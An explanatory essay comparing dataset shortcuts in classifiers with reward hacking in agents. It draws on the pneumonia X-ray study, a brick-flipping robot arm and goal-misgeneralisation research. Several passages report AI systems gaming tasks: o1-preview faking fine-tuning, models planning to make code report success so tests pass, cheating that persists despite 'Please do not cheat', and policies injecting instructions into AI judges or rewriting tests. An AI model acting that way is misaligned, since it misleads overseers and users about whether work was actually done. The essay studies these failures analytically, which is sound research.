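# Whether dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal are the same phenomenon

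## Dataset shortcuts, training-signal exploits and what it would mean for them to be the same

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting it to improve a number, called the training signal. This number is only a proxy for what the designers want (the intended target), and a system can sometimes improve it without achieving that target. Researchers use two terms for this failure. Those who study classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, call it a dataset shortcut, meaning a learned rule that relies on an incidental feature of the data, scores well on similar data and fails elsewhere. In work on agents, which act and learn from the results, the term is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores highly but that anyone who knew the designers' intention would mark down. Whether these are the same phenomenon matters because writers on AI safety cite shortcuts in classifiers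 as evidence about reward hacking.

### The hospital and the brick

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive scan above a random negative one (guessing gets 0.5). A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

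The uneven rates of disease explain much of the high score. By the study's counts, about 91% of the positive scans in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH. If one positive and one negative scan are picked at random, the hospital is enough to rank them correctly roughly 73% of the time. A rule that ranked scans only by hospital scored 0.861.

To test whether networks used this, the team assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals, so the design isolates the effect of the link between hospital and disease. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the training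 hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set held only 39 positive scans.

The study does not support stronger retellings such as The Gradient's popular 2020 article *Shortcuts*, in which the classifier looks only at a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The near-perfect recognition of hospitals (99.95% of NIH scans) came from a separate network trained for that purpose, and that network did not need the token, because most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital on their own. The pooled pneumonia network also did about as well within each hospital as networks trained on that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). Recognising the hospital cannot help when all the scans come from the same one. Recognising the ward might, since another network distinguished Mount Sinai's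 inpatient scans from its emergency scans without a single error, and the inpatients had more pneumonia. The pooled network therefore used signs of both disease and place, and its headline score owed a good deal to the signs of place.

The other case comes from robotics. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. Giving the agent one point for a finished stack and zero otherwise taught it nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. Their program counted the brick as grasped whenever it was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only a brick in the gripper could get that high. One version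 they tried while designing these rewards measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over.

The 2017 paper mentions this in part of one sentence, in a list of things that went wrong, and links to a video. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a fuller account in *Specification gaming*. They say the reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face, and turning the block upside down raises that face without stacking it. Nobody reported how often the flip occurred, but the final policies from Popov's team stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts, so it was a temporary fault in a design that eventually worked.

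### What training does in each case

A classifier has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and training looks for values of $\theta$ that make the average loss on labelled examples small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a scan, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the probability of pneumonia that the network outputs, and $\ell$ a penalty for the distance between that probability and the label. Zech and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for a positive scan is minus the logarithm of the probability, so it penalizes a confident wrong answer much more than a hesitant one. The formula compares the network's output with the label, not with the actual state of the patient's lungs. For most of the scans, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and possible pneumonia was labeled as pneumonia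 more readily at Mount Sinai than elsewhere.

An agent in reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers. It has a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the reward it can expect:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r(x_t,u_t)\Big]$$

At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $x_t$, takes an action $u_t$ and receives a reward $r$. The factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, discounts later rewards, and $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Reward depends on the state, so the agent keeps receiving it for as long as the brick stays upside down. Each attempt in the Lego task lasted 150 steps.

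In the classifier's formula, $\theta$ affects only the predictions on a fixed set of examples, but in the agent's formula it also affects the examples themselves, through $\rho_\theta$, the distribution of attempts that the current policy produces. Popov and colleagues likewise note that a supervised dataset is typically fixed, whereas a policy's quality affects the data it will learn from. A classifier that comes to rely on hospital marks does not cause more Mount Sinai scans to appear in its training set, but an agent that discovers the flip performs more flips and then trains on them.

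The same scheme covers language models. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action, but the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI judgements. The evaluator is whatever produces the score. It was a label for the X-ray network and a few lines of code for the Lego agent. For other systems it is a suite of software tests or a person.

### Where shortcuts sit among possible rules

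The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which arranges all the rules a system might learn in nested sets. Its example is a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

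The outermost set contains every possible rule, and most of them are useless. For example, "Call it a star if any pixel is white" fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these fit only those particular pictures and fail on new ones of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A smaller set inside it contains the rules that also work on new pictures from the same distribution, which is the standard test in machine learning. In the toy task, at least three rules pass this test. They use shape, location, and the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller. The innermost set contains only the intended solution, shape, which still works when someone moves or resizes the objects. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the standard test but are outside this innermost set.

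Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers on the task, and it sorted new pictures easily. When they moved the objects, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to sort by location. Moving the objects is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it later meets. Without some kind of shift, we cannot tell from the scores which rule the network has learned.

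The Gradient's article concludes that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training setup, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn one rather than the other. That is right about the data, but the network's architecture also helped determine which solution it learned. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Inductive bias is this tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions before others that score equally well. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the combined effect of architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

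The pooled pneumonia network is at least partly a shortcut solution. It passed the standard test because the scans that Zech's team held back came from the same two hospitals as the training scans, and its score dropped on scans from Indiana. But a change of hospital does not expose every shortcut. The study mentions pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many scans that show the condition also show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. This rule might work at any hospital with similar practice and still fail on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones a diagnosis would help. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which shift one considers, and the relevant shift depends on what the system is for.

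### Exploits, and the other thing called reward hacking

An exploit is behaviour that the training signal scores highly but that a judge who knew the designers' intention would score low. This definition does not require a distribution shift. Flipping the brick, for example, was already a failure in the simulator where the agent learned to do it.

Formal versions of the idea compare the reward that training uses, $\tilde r$, with the one the judge would give, $r^*$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when $\tilde r$ fails to preserve the order in which $r^*$ ranks outputs. It says reward hacking occurs when training shifts a system towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes its definition of reward hacking as the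 first formal one. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

If an exploit must lower the true reward, the Lego agent's flip may not count as one. If the agent had never stacked a brick before it learned to flip one, its true score was zero throughout and so never fell. Most people would still call the flip an exploit, which is a reason to prefer the looser wording that mentions the judge.

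Someone still has to judge whether a solution is an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with move 37, the play by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. No human expected either solution, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it".

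The term is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for the comparison with shortcuts. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, points out that people use it both for exploiting a misspecified reward during training, which is what "exploit" means above, and for task gaming, which is cheating on a task set in the prompt. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script so that it copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights, to "simulate" fine-tuning. This was plainly cheating, but it earned o1-preview no reward in the technical sense, because an evaluation of this kind does not update the model being tested.

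Anyone can recognise task gaming from the task and the behaviour. Diagnosing an exploit also requires knowing what the training reward was, because the same behaviour may have earned a high reward in one training run and a low one in another.

Training-signal exploits and task gaming can each occur without the other. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that didn't, so training made the mentions more frequent. Mentioning the creatures did not help the models cheat on any task a user had set, so this was a training-signal exploit without task gaming. Flattery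 that a reward model favours is another example.

However, according to the LessWrong post, models can learn to game tasks from training with perfect outcome labels, and training on documents about reward hacking also leads them to do it. The post also suggests, as speculation, that sound reinforcement learning may teach models a persistence that later leads them to cheat.

Cheating on a task is often also the behaviour that training would reward. For example, Rogero reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote during training on coding problems, including a plan to have a program immediately report success when its input was empty, because the tests checked nothing more.

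Exploits of a training signal are the counterpart of dataset shortcuts because both arise from training against a score. Task gaming is evidence about such exploits only if someone shows that training rewarded that sort of cheating. In METR's figures from 2025, which Rogero reprints, the rate of cheating on one prompt was 80%, and it stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." These figures show how models behave when given a task, but not whether training rewarded the cheating.

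### Four things "the same" could mean

Some authors have treated one of these failures as a case of the other. Geirhos and colleagues count loopholes in reward functions as a kind of shortcut, and their example is an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Rogero instead counts shortcuts as reward hacking. He writes that the pneumonia models "reward hacked", and that this can happen without reinforcement learning as long as one measure is used as a proxy for another. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues against this broad usage in a footnote. It grants that one could assign an implicit reward function to any training process, but calls the result unnatural and unhelpfully broad.

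Whether dataset shortcuts and training-signal exploits are the same phenomenon is partly a question of definition, which readers can settle as they please. But people base four claims on these terms that choosing a definition doesn't settle, and some of those claims could be true while others are false.

The claim may be that both have the same cause. One candidate is that training keeps whatever improves the score, and a cue (a feature that goes along with a good score without being the intended target) can be easier to reach than the target. But causes can be described at several levels. At a more immediate level, the pneumonia shortcut arose because researchers pooled patients from hospitals with different pneumonia rates, and the flip arose because a programmer measured height from the wrong point on a brick. Anyone who claims a common cause has to say at what level it is shared and show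 that, at that level, it explains more than these immediate causes do.

Shared formal structure is a weaker claim and easier to establish. It requires only that both failures can be written as a proxy score that rises while the true score does not. A swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation without sharing a mechanism. The two training formulas also differ in one place, since only the agent's data distribution depends on $\theta$.

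An engineer will care more about whether the same repairs work. Zech's team nearly closed the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana by equalising disease rates, without changing the loss function. Similar rebalancing would not have stopped the flip in the Lego task from earning reward as long as the reward was measured from the wrong point. The data still mattered in that task. When Popov and colleagues started attempts partway along a successful trajectory, the agent could learn from the plain reward for a finished stack, without the flawed grasping term.

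The last claim, which arguments about AI risk depend on, is that shortcuts in classifiers are evidence about exploits by agents. Structural similarity gives this inference little support, because it shows that exploits are possible but not how often they occur. A common cause would give it more support, provided the cause is similarly strong in both settings. The inference from "networks pick up whatever predicts the label" to "agents repeat whatever earns reward" is fairly direct. Concluding that "agents will deceive the people who score them" requires a further premise about how a system represents its evaluator, and a study of shortcuts in X-ray classifiers cannot establish that premise.

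## What the two have in common

The best-known argument for treating shortcuts and exploits as one phenomenon is a single paragraph on reinforcement learning, in which Geirhos and colleagues write that reward functions "all too often contain unexpected shortcuts", which make reward hacking possible. They also include robots that adapt to the peculiarities of a simulator and then fail in the real world. In each case, a system can score well without having the ability or solving the problem that the score is meant to measure. A dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for the ability researchers care about, and a reward function is likewise only a measure of how close a system is to solving a problem. Geirhos and colleagues find the same pattern outside machine learning. Rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls by sight were smelling the paint, and a student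 who memorises a textbook can do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who tries to understand it.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" counts reward exploits as shortcuts, but its definition of a shortcut does not quite cover them because it requires a failure under changed conditions. The Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing, for example, was already failing in the game it learned on.

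Others have made the weaker claim that the two are related, without saying that one is a case of the other. AI researcher Lilian Weng's survey *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2024), as quoted by Deng and Yang (2024), calls shortcut learning in classification "a concept closely related to reward hacking". Deng and Yang develop the link through training data. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a language model fitted to their preferences may learn to write at length instead of writing well, which they call "Data-Induced Reward Hacking". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* makes a similar point about hidden correlations in a training environment, which a model can exploit even when the reward function is correct. Researchers have also compared shortcuts with things other than reward hacking. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious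 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which tries to unify the field's terms under one formal definition, connects shortcuts with bias, causality and security.

Wang and colleagues, a group at Fudan University, go furthest. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis starts from the fact that what people want from an answer depends on many features at once, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator has to turn all of them into one number:

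$$e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $z$ the full set of relevant features and $C$ the compression. Because $C$ discards information, answers of very different quality can receive the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator might score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Under the hypothesis, training pushes a policy into these blind spots because reaching a high score there takes less computation, and repeated rounds of repairing the evaluator and retraining the policy often entrench the blind spots instead of removing them.

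The survey sorts exploits into four levels by what they act on. At the lowest level, a policy amplifies surface features that correlate with high scores, such as length or flattery. At the second, it produces reasoning that looks sound but did not lead to the answer. At the third, it manipulates the evaluator, for instance by putting instructions to an AI judge in its answer. At the highest, it changes the environment, for instance by rewriting the tests it has to pass.

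The lowest level is easy to recognise as shortcut learning, since a padded answer exploits the same link between length and approval that Deng and Yang describe. The resemblance weakens at higher levels, and Wang and colleagues call the move to the evaluator level a phase transition. They also claim that systems escalate from one level to the next, which goes further than classifying the levels. In one experiment they cite, Denison and colleagues trained assistants on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and success at the early ones made later tampering with rewards more likely. But the experimenters had arranged the tasks in order of severity, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training presents a similar progression.

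### A measured score and an intended value

The structure that these accounts share takes only a few steps to state. Each solution $h$ that a system might learn has a measured score $M(h)$ and a value to the designers $V(h)$, and training responds only to $M$. In the simplest case, two solutions get the same score although one is better:

$$M(h_1)=M(h_2),\qquad V(h_1)>V(h_2)$$

Nothing in the score then favours $h_1$, so the system's inductive bias determines which of the two it learns. The toy task with stars and moons is an example of this.

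In the pneumonia study, $M$ is the score on new scans from the two training hospitals, and $V$ is how well the network detects pneumonia in patients anywhere. The rule based on the hospital alone (0.861) outscored the network that Zech and colleagues trained with equal disease rates at both hospitals, where knowing the hospital did not help (0.739). That network had far fewer scans to learn from, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network using only the lungs would have scored worse than a rule that ignored them. A network that could predict every label from the lungs would have beaten both, but any other network could raise its score by also using the hospital as a shortcut.

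For the Lego agent, $M$ is the total reward and $V$ is whether the bricks end up stacked. Here the tie affects only the grasping reward, which was the same for an upturned brick as for a lifted one. A finished stack still earned more, assuming the faulty version used the published amounts, so flipping the brick was not the best solution even by $M$. The agent presumably learned to flip the brick because that takes less skill than gripping it and placing it on another.

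The two cases therefore differ from the simple picture in opposite directions. The classifier scored higher with the unintended solution than it would have with any realistic version of the intended one. The agent would have scored higher with the intended solution, but that solution was harder to find. To cover both cases, the frame has to allow that a system can end up with an unintended solution either because that solution scores better or because it is easier to learn.

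### Why the easier solution wins

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) experimentally separated the influence of a cue's predictivity from that of its availability. They define predictivity as how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability as how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

They built artificial datasets in which each example belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has two hidden features, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$. The predictivity of a feature is the chance that its sign matches the class:

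$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The network does not receive these features directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without making it more reliable. Some use of the shortcut is statistically justified because it carries information about the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the data and counted only the excess reliance on the shortcut. They call this excess the shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1.

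The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples and kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on it once it was more available than the core feature. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it even though it was less predictive. In one such condition, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, and the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers to the network. Networks with only linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

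A much smaller advantage than sixty-four-fold amplification had the same effect in images. The team showed ResNet-18, a standard image network, pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. They controlled the circle's availability through its size. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied too heavily on it, even when the square predicted the class better. They then used photographs of birds against different backgrounds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures whose background indicated the wrong class fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on these pictures.

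Hermann and colleagues also analyze very wide networks with one hidden layer mathematically. If the units are linear, availability doesn't affect which feature the network is more sensitive to. If they are ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is availability and $\mu_i$ is a quantity that rises with predictivity. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so it is no reason to expect a noticeable effect at 1.24.

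Another experiment comes closer to the simple case, in which two solutions get almost the same score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, wanted to keep people from training networks on images without permission. They changed one pixel in every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, using the same position and colour for all the pictures in a category. A ResNet-18 trained on the original pictures classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 99.97% for one trained on the altered pictures. A good solution would therefore have scored almost as well on the altered pictures, but the network trained on them got only 15.56% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 94.01% after normal training. When the team moved the altered pixels onto other pictures, the network chose the category that matched the pixel 72.43%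 of the time.

Wu and colleagues explain this by the tendency of gradient descent to stop at a solution near its starting point, and the network trained on altered pictures did move a shorter distance. Another of their results is harder to fit to that explanation. When they took a network that had already learned the original pictures and trained it further on the altered ones, it still ended up relying on the pixel, although by their explanation it should have stayed close to its original solution. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows how strongly an available cue can affect what a network learns. It doesn't show how often ordinary data contains such a cue, because this one was designed to be easy to learn.

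Language models behave similarly on at least one test of this kind. A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes fine-tuning a model to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, which it could do equally well by language or by type of text. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language. The post concludes that language is in some sense the stronger feature. This is close to what Hermann and colleagues mean by availability, though here nobody had set the strength in advance.

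All these experiments concern classification. For agents, the mathematics of reinforcement learning gives easy solutions a comparable advantage, as a simplified version of the Lego task shows. Suppose the agent makes one choice per attempt and has a number $\theta_k$ for each option, with a higher number giving that option a higher probability $\pi_k$ (by the usual softmax formula). Lifting the brick and flipping it both earn one point, and anything else earns nothing. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then changes the numbers for lifting and flipping at the rate

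$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=\pi_k\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's current chance of earning the point. The factor $\pi_k$ means that an option gains in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it. Say the agent begins by flipping the brick in 2% of attempts, lifting it in 1%, and doing something else, treated as a single option, in the remaining 97%. By the time it earns the point in 99% of attempts, flips outnumber lifts by about fifty to one, although the reward never distinguished between them.

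The factor $1-p$ also appears when classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. The gradient from each example at the network's output is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once the network gets the right answers from an easy cue, little gradient remains for learning anything else. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning after finding a simple predictor. This is the best reason to think that shortcuts and exploits share a mechanism as well as a description, because in both settings whatever succeeds first weakens the signal from which the system might have learned an alternative.

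But the early advantage has a different source in each. A classifier receives both cues with every example from the start, so the advantage depends on how prominent each cue is in the input and how easily the architecture learns it. An agent learns only from what it has tried, so the advantage depends on what its early behaviour happens to produce. For example, a brick is probably easier to knock over than to grip, regardless of the network's inputs.

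### A frame that fits every failed proxy

The pneumonia network and the Lego agent both fit the frame of $M$ and $V$, but this is weak evidence that they have anything more specific in common, because the frame also fits many other cases. The rats and the student fit it, as do the examples that open Skalse and colleagues' paper: a boat that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing a race, an evolved circuit that picks up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own, and universities that reject their best applicants to look selective.

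A theorem from the same paper reinforces the doubt. Skalse and colleagues show that, unless a proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, it is safe to optimise over every possible random policy only if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. Practically any proxy thus has a gap between $M$ and $V$ somewhere. The paper also shows that safe and useful pairs of rewards always exist for any finite set of policies, so a proxy's safety in practice depends on which policies training visits, and the frame does not specify that.

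*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a narrower and more informative definition of reward hacking. It counts something as reward hacking only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under an ordinary "base policy" and the correlation breaks down under optimisation. This resembles the definition of a shortcut, with the base policy in place of the training data. The narrower definition excludes proxies that were never related to the target, but it still describes a failure after the fact and does not predict which of several possible failures will occur.

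The frame would become informative if it included the claim that some measure of ease, taken before training, predicts both which cues classifiers adopt and which exploits agents adopt. One candidate for classifiers is how easily a simple linear readout can recover a feature from the untrained network. Earlier work that Hermann and colleagues cite found that, of two equally predictive image features, networks typically favour the one that is easier to recover this way. Someone could take the same kind of measurement for a set of exploits, record how often the untrained policy produces each one by chance, and test which better predicts the exploits that reinforcement learning reaches. If only the frequency mattered, what we know about availability in classifiers would be of little use for agents, even though both cases fit the frame.

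EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built materials that could be used for such a test. Its progress report *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, which the group built to study how hacking emerges during reinforcement learning.

### From shortcuts to exploits in four premises

The inference that people draw from shortcuts in classifiers to exploits by agents is easier to assess as an explicit argument:

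1. Among solutions that score about equally well, training tends to reach those that are easiest to learn.
2. For many tasks, some exploit is easier to learn than the intended behaviour.
3. Training can reach that exploit from where the system starts.
4. The evaluator scores the exploit at least as highly as any intended behaviour that training could reach.

If all four hold, training will tend to produce exploits. The fourth is slightly stronger than necessary, since the Lego agent flipped its brick even though a finished stack would probably have scored higher. But when the exploit scores lower, further training can eventually lead to the higher-scoring behaviour, so the conclusion is less certain.

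Research on shortcuts bears directly on the first premise. Hermann and colleagues found that their classifiers sometimes relied on the easier cue even when it was less reliable, which supports a stronger claim than the premise for classifiers. Agents and language models are also neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so it would be surprising if none of this carried over. How much carries over depends on whether ease of recognition or ease of discovery has more influence on what an agent learns.

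Whether an exploit is easier than honest work depends on the task, so evidence from X-ray scans can't show that it is easier in software engineering. Part of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is that high scores are easier to get in an evaluator's blind spots. This is plainly true of padding an answer, but less clear for more elaborate exploits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post by someone who has collected such cases, says that many of them would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. An exploit like that may still be easier than the task it replaces, but it is harder than recognizing a hospital's mark on a scan, and a weaker model may be unable to do either the exploit or the task.

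There is some evidence against the third premise, at least for certain models. EleutherAI had more trouble than expected getting models to hack rewards through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Alibaba's Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. When EleutherAI trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the habit much more readily, so the obstacle may be specific to one family of models. A classifier faces no comparable obstacle, because it doesn't have to find the hospital's mark by chance.

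The evidence on language models is strongest for the premise about the evaluator. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 conference paper, measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. The models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence despite earlier attempts to fix them, and the study also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models. According to the paper, the simpler biases come from spurious correlations. Shortcut research therefore also bears indirectly on this premise when the evaluator is a trained network, but not when it is a few lines of code, as it was for the Lego agent.

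## Who is fooled, and whether the score itself is wrong

An exploit depends on an evaluator that gives a high score to bad behaviour, but a dataset shortcut can work even when the scoring is correct. Suppose a network labels a Mount Sinai scan positive for pneumonia because it recognises the hospital, and the patient does have pneumonia. The answer is right, so the low loss is correct. The designers are misled because they take the good score as a sign that the network can detect pneumonia from the lungs, and they learn otherwise when it makes errors at another hospital. The Lego agent, by contrast, was already failing at its task during training, and its reward program gave that behaviour a high score.

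### Regrading the training outputs

The definitions of a shortcut and an exploit suggest a test for telling them apart, in which a perfect judge regrades every output the system produced in training and we compare the new scores with the old ones. The judge knows what the designers wanted and can look at anything relevant, such as the patient's lungs or the far side of the brick.

Output $y$ in situation $x$ received the score $s(x,y)$, and the judge's score for it is $s^*(x,y)$. If the two scores agree on all the training outputs, training never rewarded anything it shouldn't have, and any later failure comes from what the system learned from correct scores. If training reinforced outputs that score well under $s$ and badly under $s^*$, the system has learned an exploit.

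The Lego agent is easy to classify. A judge who wanted the brick in the gripper would take away the grasping reward for every flip. That would change the scores, so the flip is an exploit.

The scores also change in a case that Krakovna and colleagues take from a 2017 experiment on learning from human feedback. A simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. A judge with a second camera would give those attempts lower scores. The human judges were fooled, whereas the Lego program only compared a height with a threshold.

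For the pneumonia network, regrading would correct some of the software-extracted labels but probably leave the shortcut in place. If pneumonia really was more common among the Mount Sinai patients, the hospital would still predict the disease after the labels were corrected, and the network would still lower its loss by using it.

No team has a perfect judge, but it can approximate one by having experts recheck a sample. Another check is to grade new data with the original evaluator. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that bad behaviour caused by a faulty reward function scores highly on that function. A system that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores poorly once the situation changes. The pneumonia network fits the second description, since labels of the same general kind were enough to expose its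 weakness in Indiana. The Lego program would have given a high score to a flipped brick in any number of new attempts. More data graded by the same evaluator can therefore reveal a shortcut but not an exploit of that evaluator.

### Incorrect and underspecified feedback

Safety researchers already draw a similar distinction. Specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues' term for exploits, involves incorrect feedback, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, and the system competently pursues an unintended one in new situations.

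*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring function they actually build, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralisation.

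Shah, Irpan and colleagues keep this division in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They trace misalignment to specifications that are either incorrect or underspecified, and they count both flawed training data and flawed reward functions as incorrect specifications. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same two categories to agents built on language models.

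Ordinary shortcuts belong with goal misgeneralisation because their training labels are correct. Shah and colleagues reach this conclusion in an appendix to their 2022 paper, which lists several image classifiers as examples. One is the pneumonia network. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. A third told wolves from huskies by the snow, after researchers had deliberately chosen wolf pictures that all had snow in them. A perfect judge would have given those pictures the same labels.

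The pneumonia network is an imperfect example of goal misgeneralisation, however. Shah and colleagues suggest that its learned goal was to detect the hospital, but its results within each hospital show that it also detected disease. Goal misgeneralisation is also supposed to involve competent behaviour, which is easier to establish for an agent than for a classifier.

Langosco and colleagues define that competence by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$ (one whole attempt). Averaging over agents that each pursue some reward function gives a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and averaging over arbitrary policies gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

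$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 to a policy that wandered at random until it came across a memorised path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

A classifier doesn't take a comparable series of actions. Shah and colleagues call the capability their image classifiers all retained "image feature detection", which almost any network has, and Langosco and colleagues say that capability failures are hard to separate from goal failures in supervised learning. So for classifiers, the useful part of the goal misgeneralization category is that the feedback was correct, and calling the hospital a goal adds little.

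### Agents that learn shortcuts from correct rewards

If shortcuts are failures under correct feedback, agents can learn them too. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and other obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

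Every training score was correct, because an agent received points if and only if it reached the coin. But during training, agents earned the same reward whether they were going to the coin or to the end of the level.

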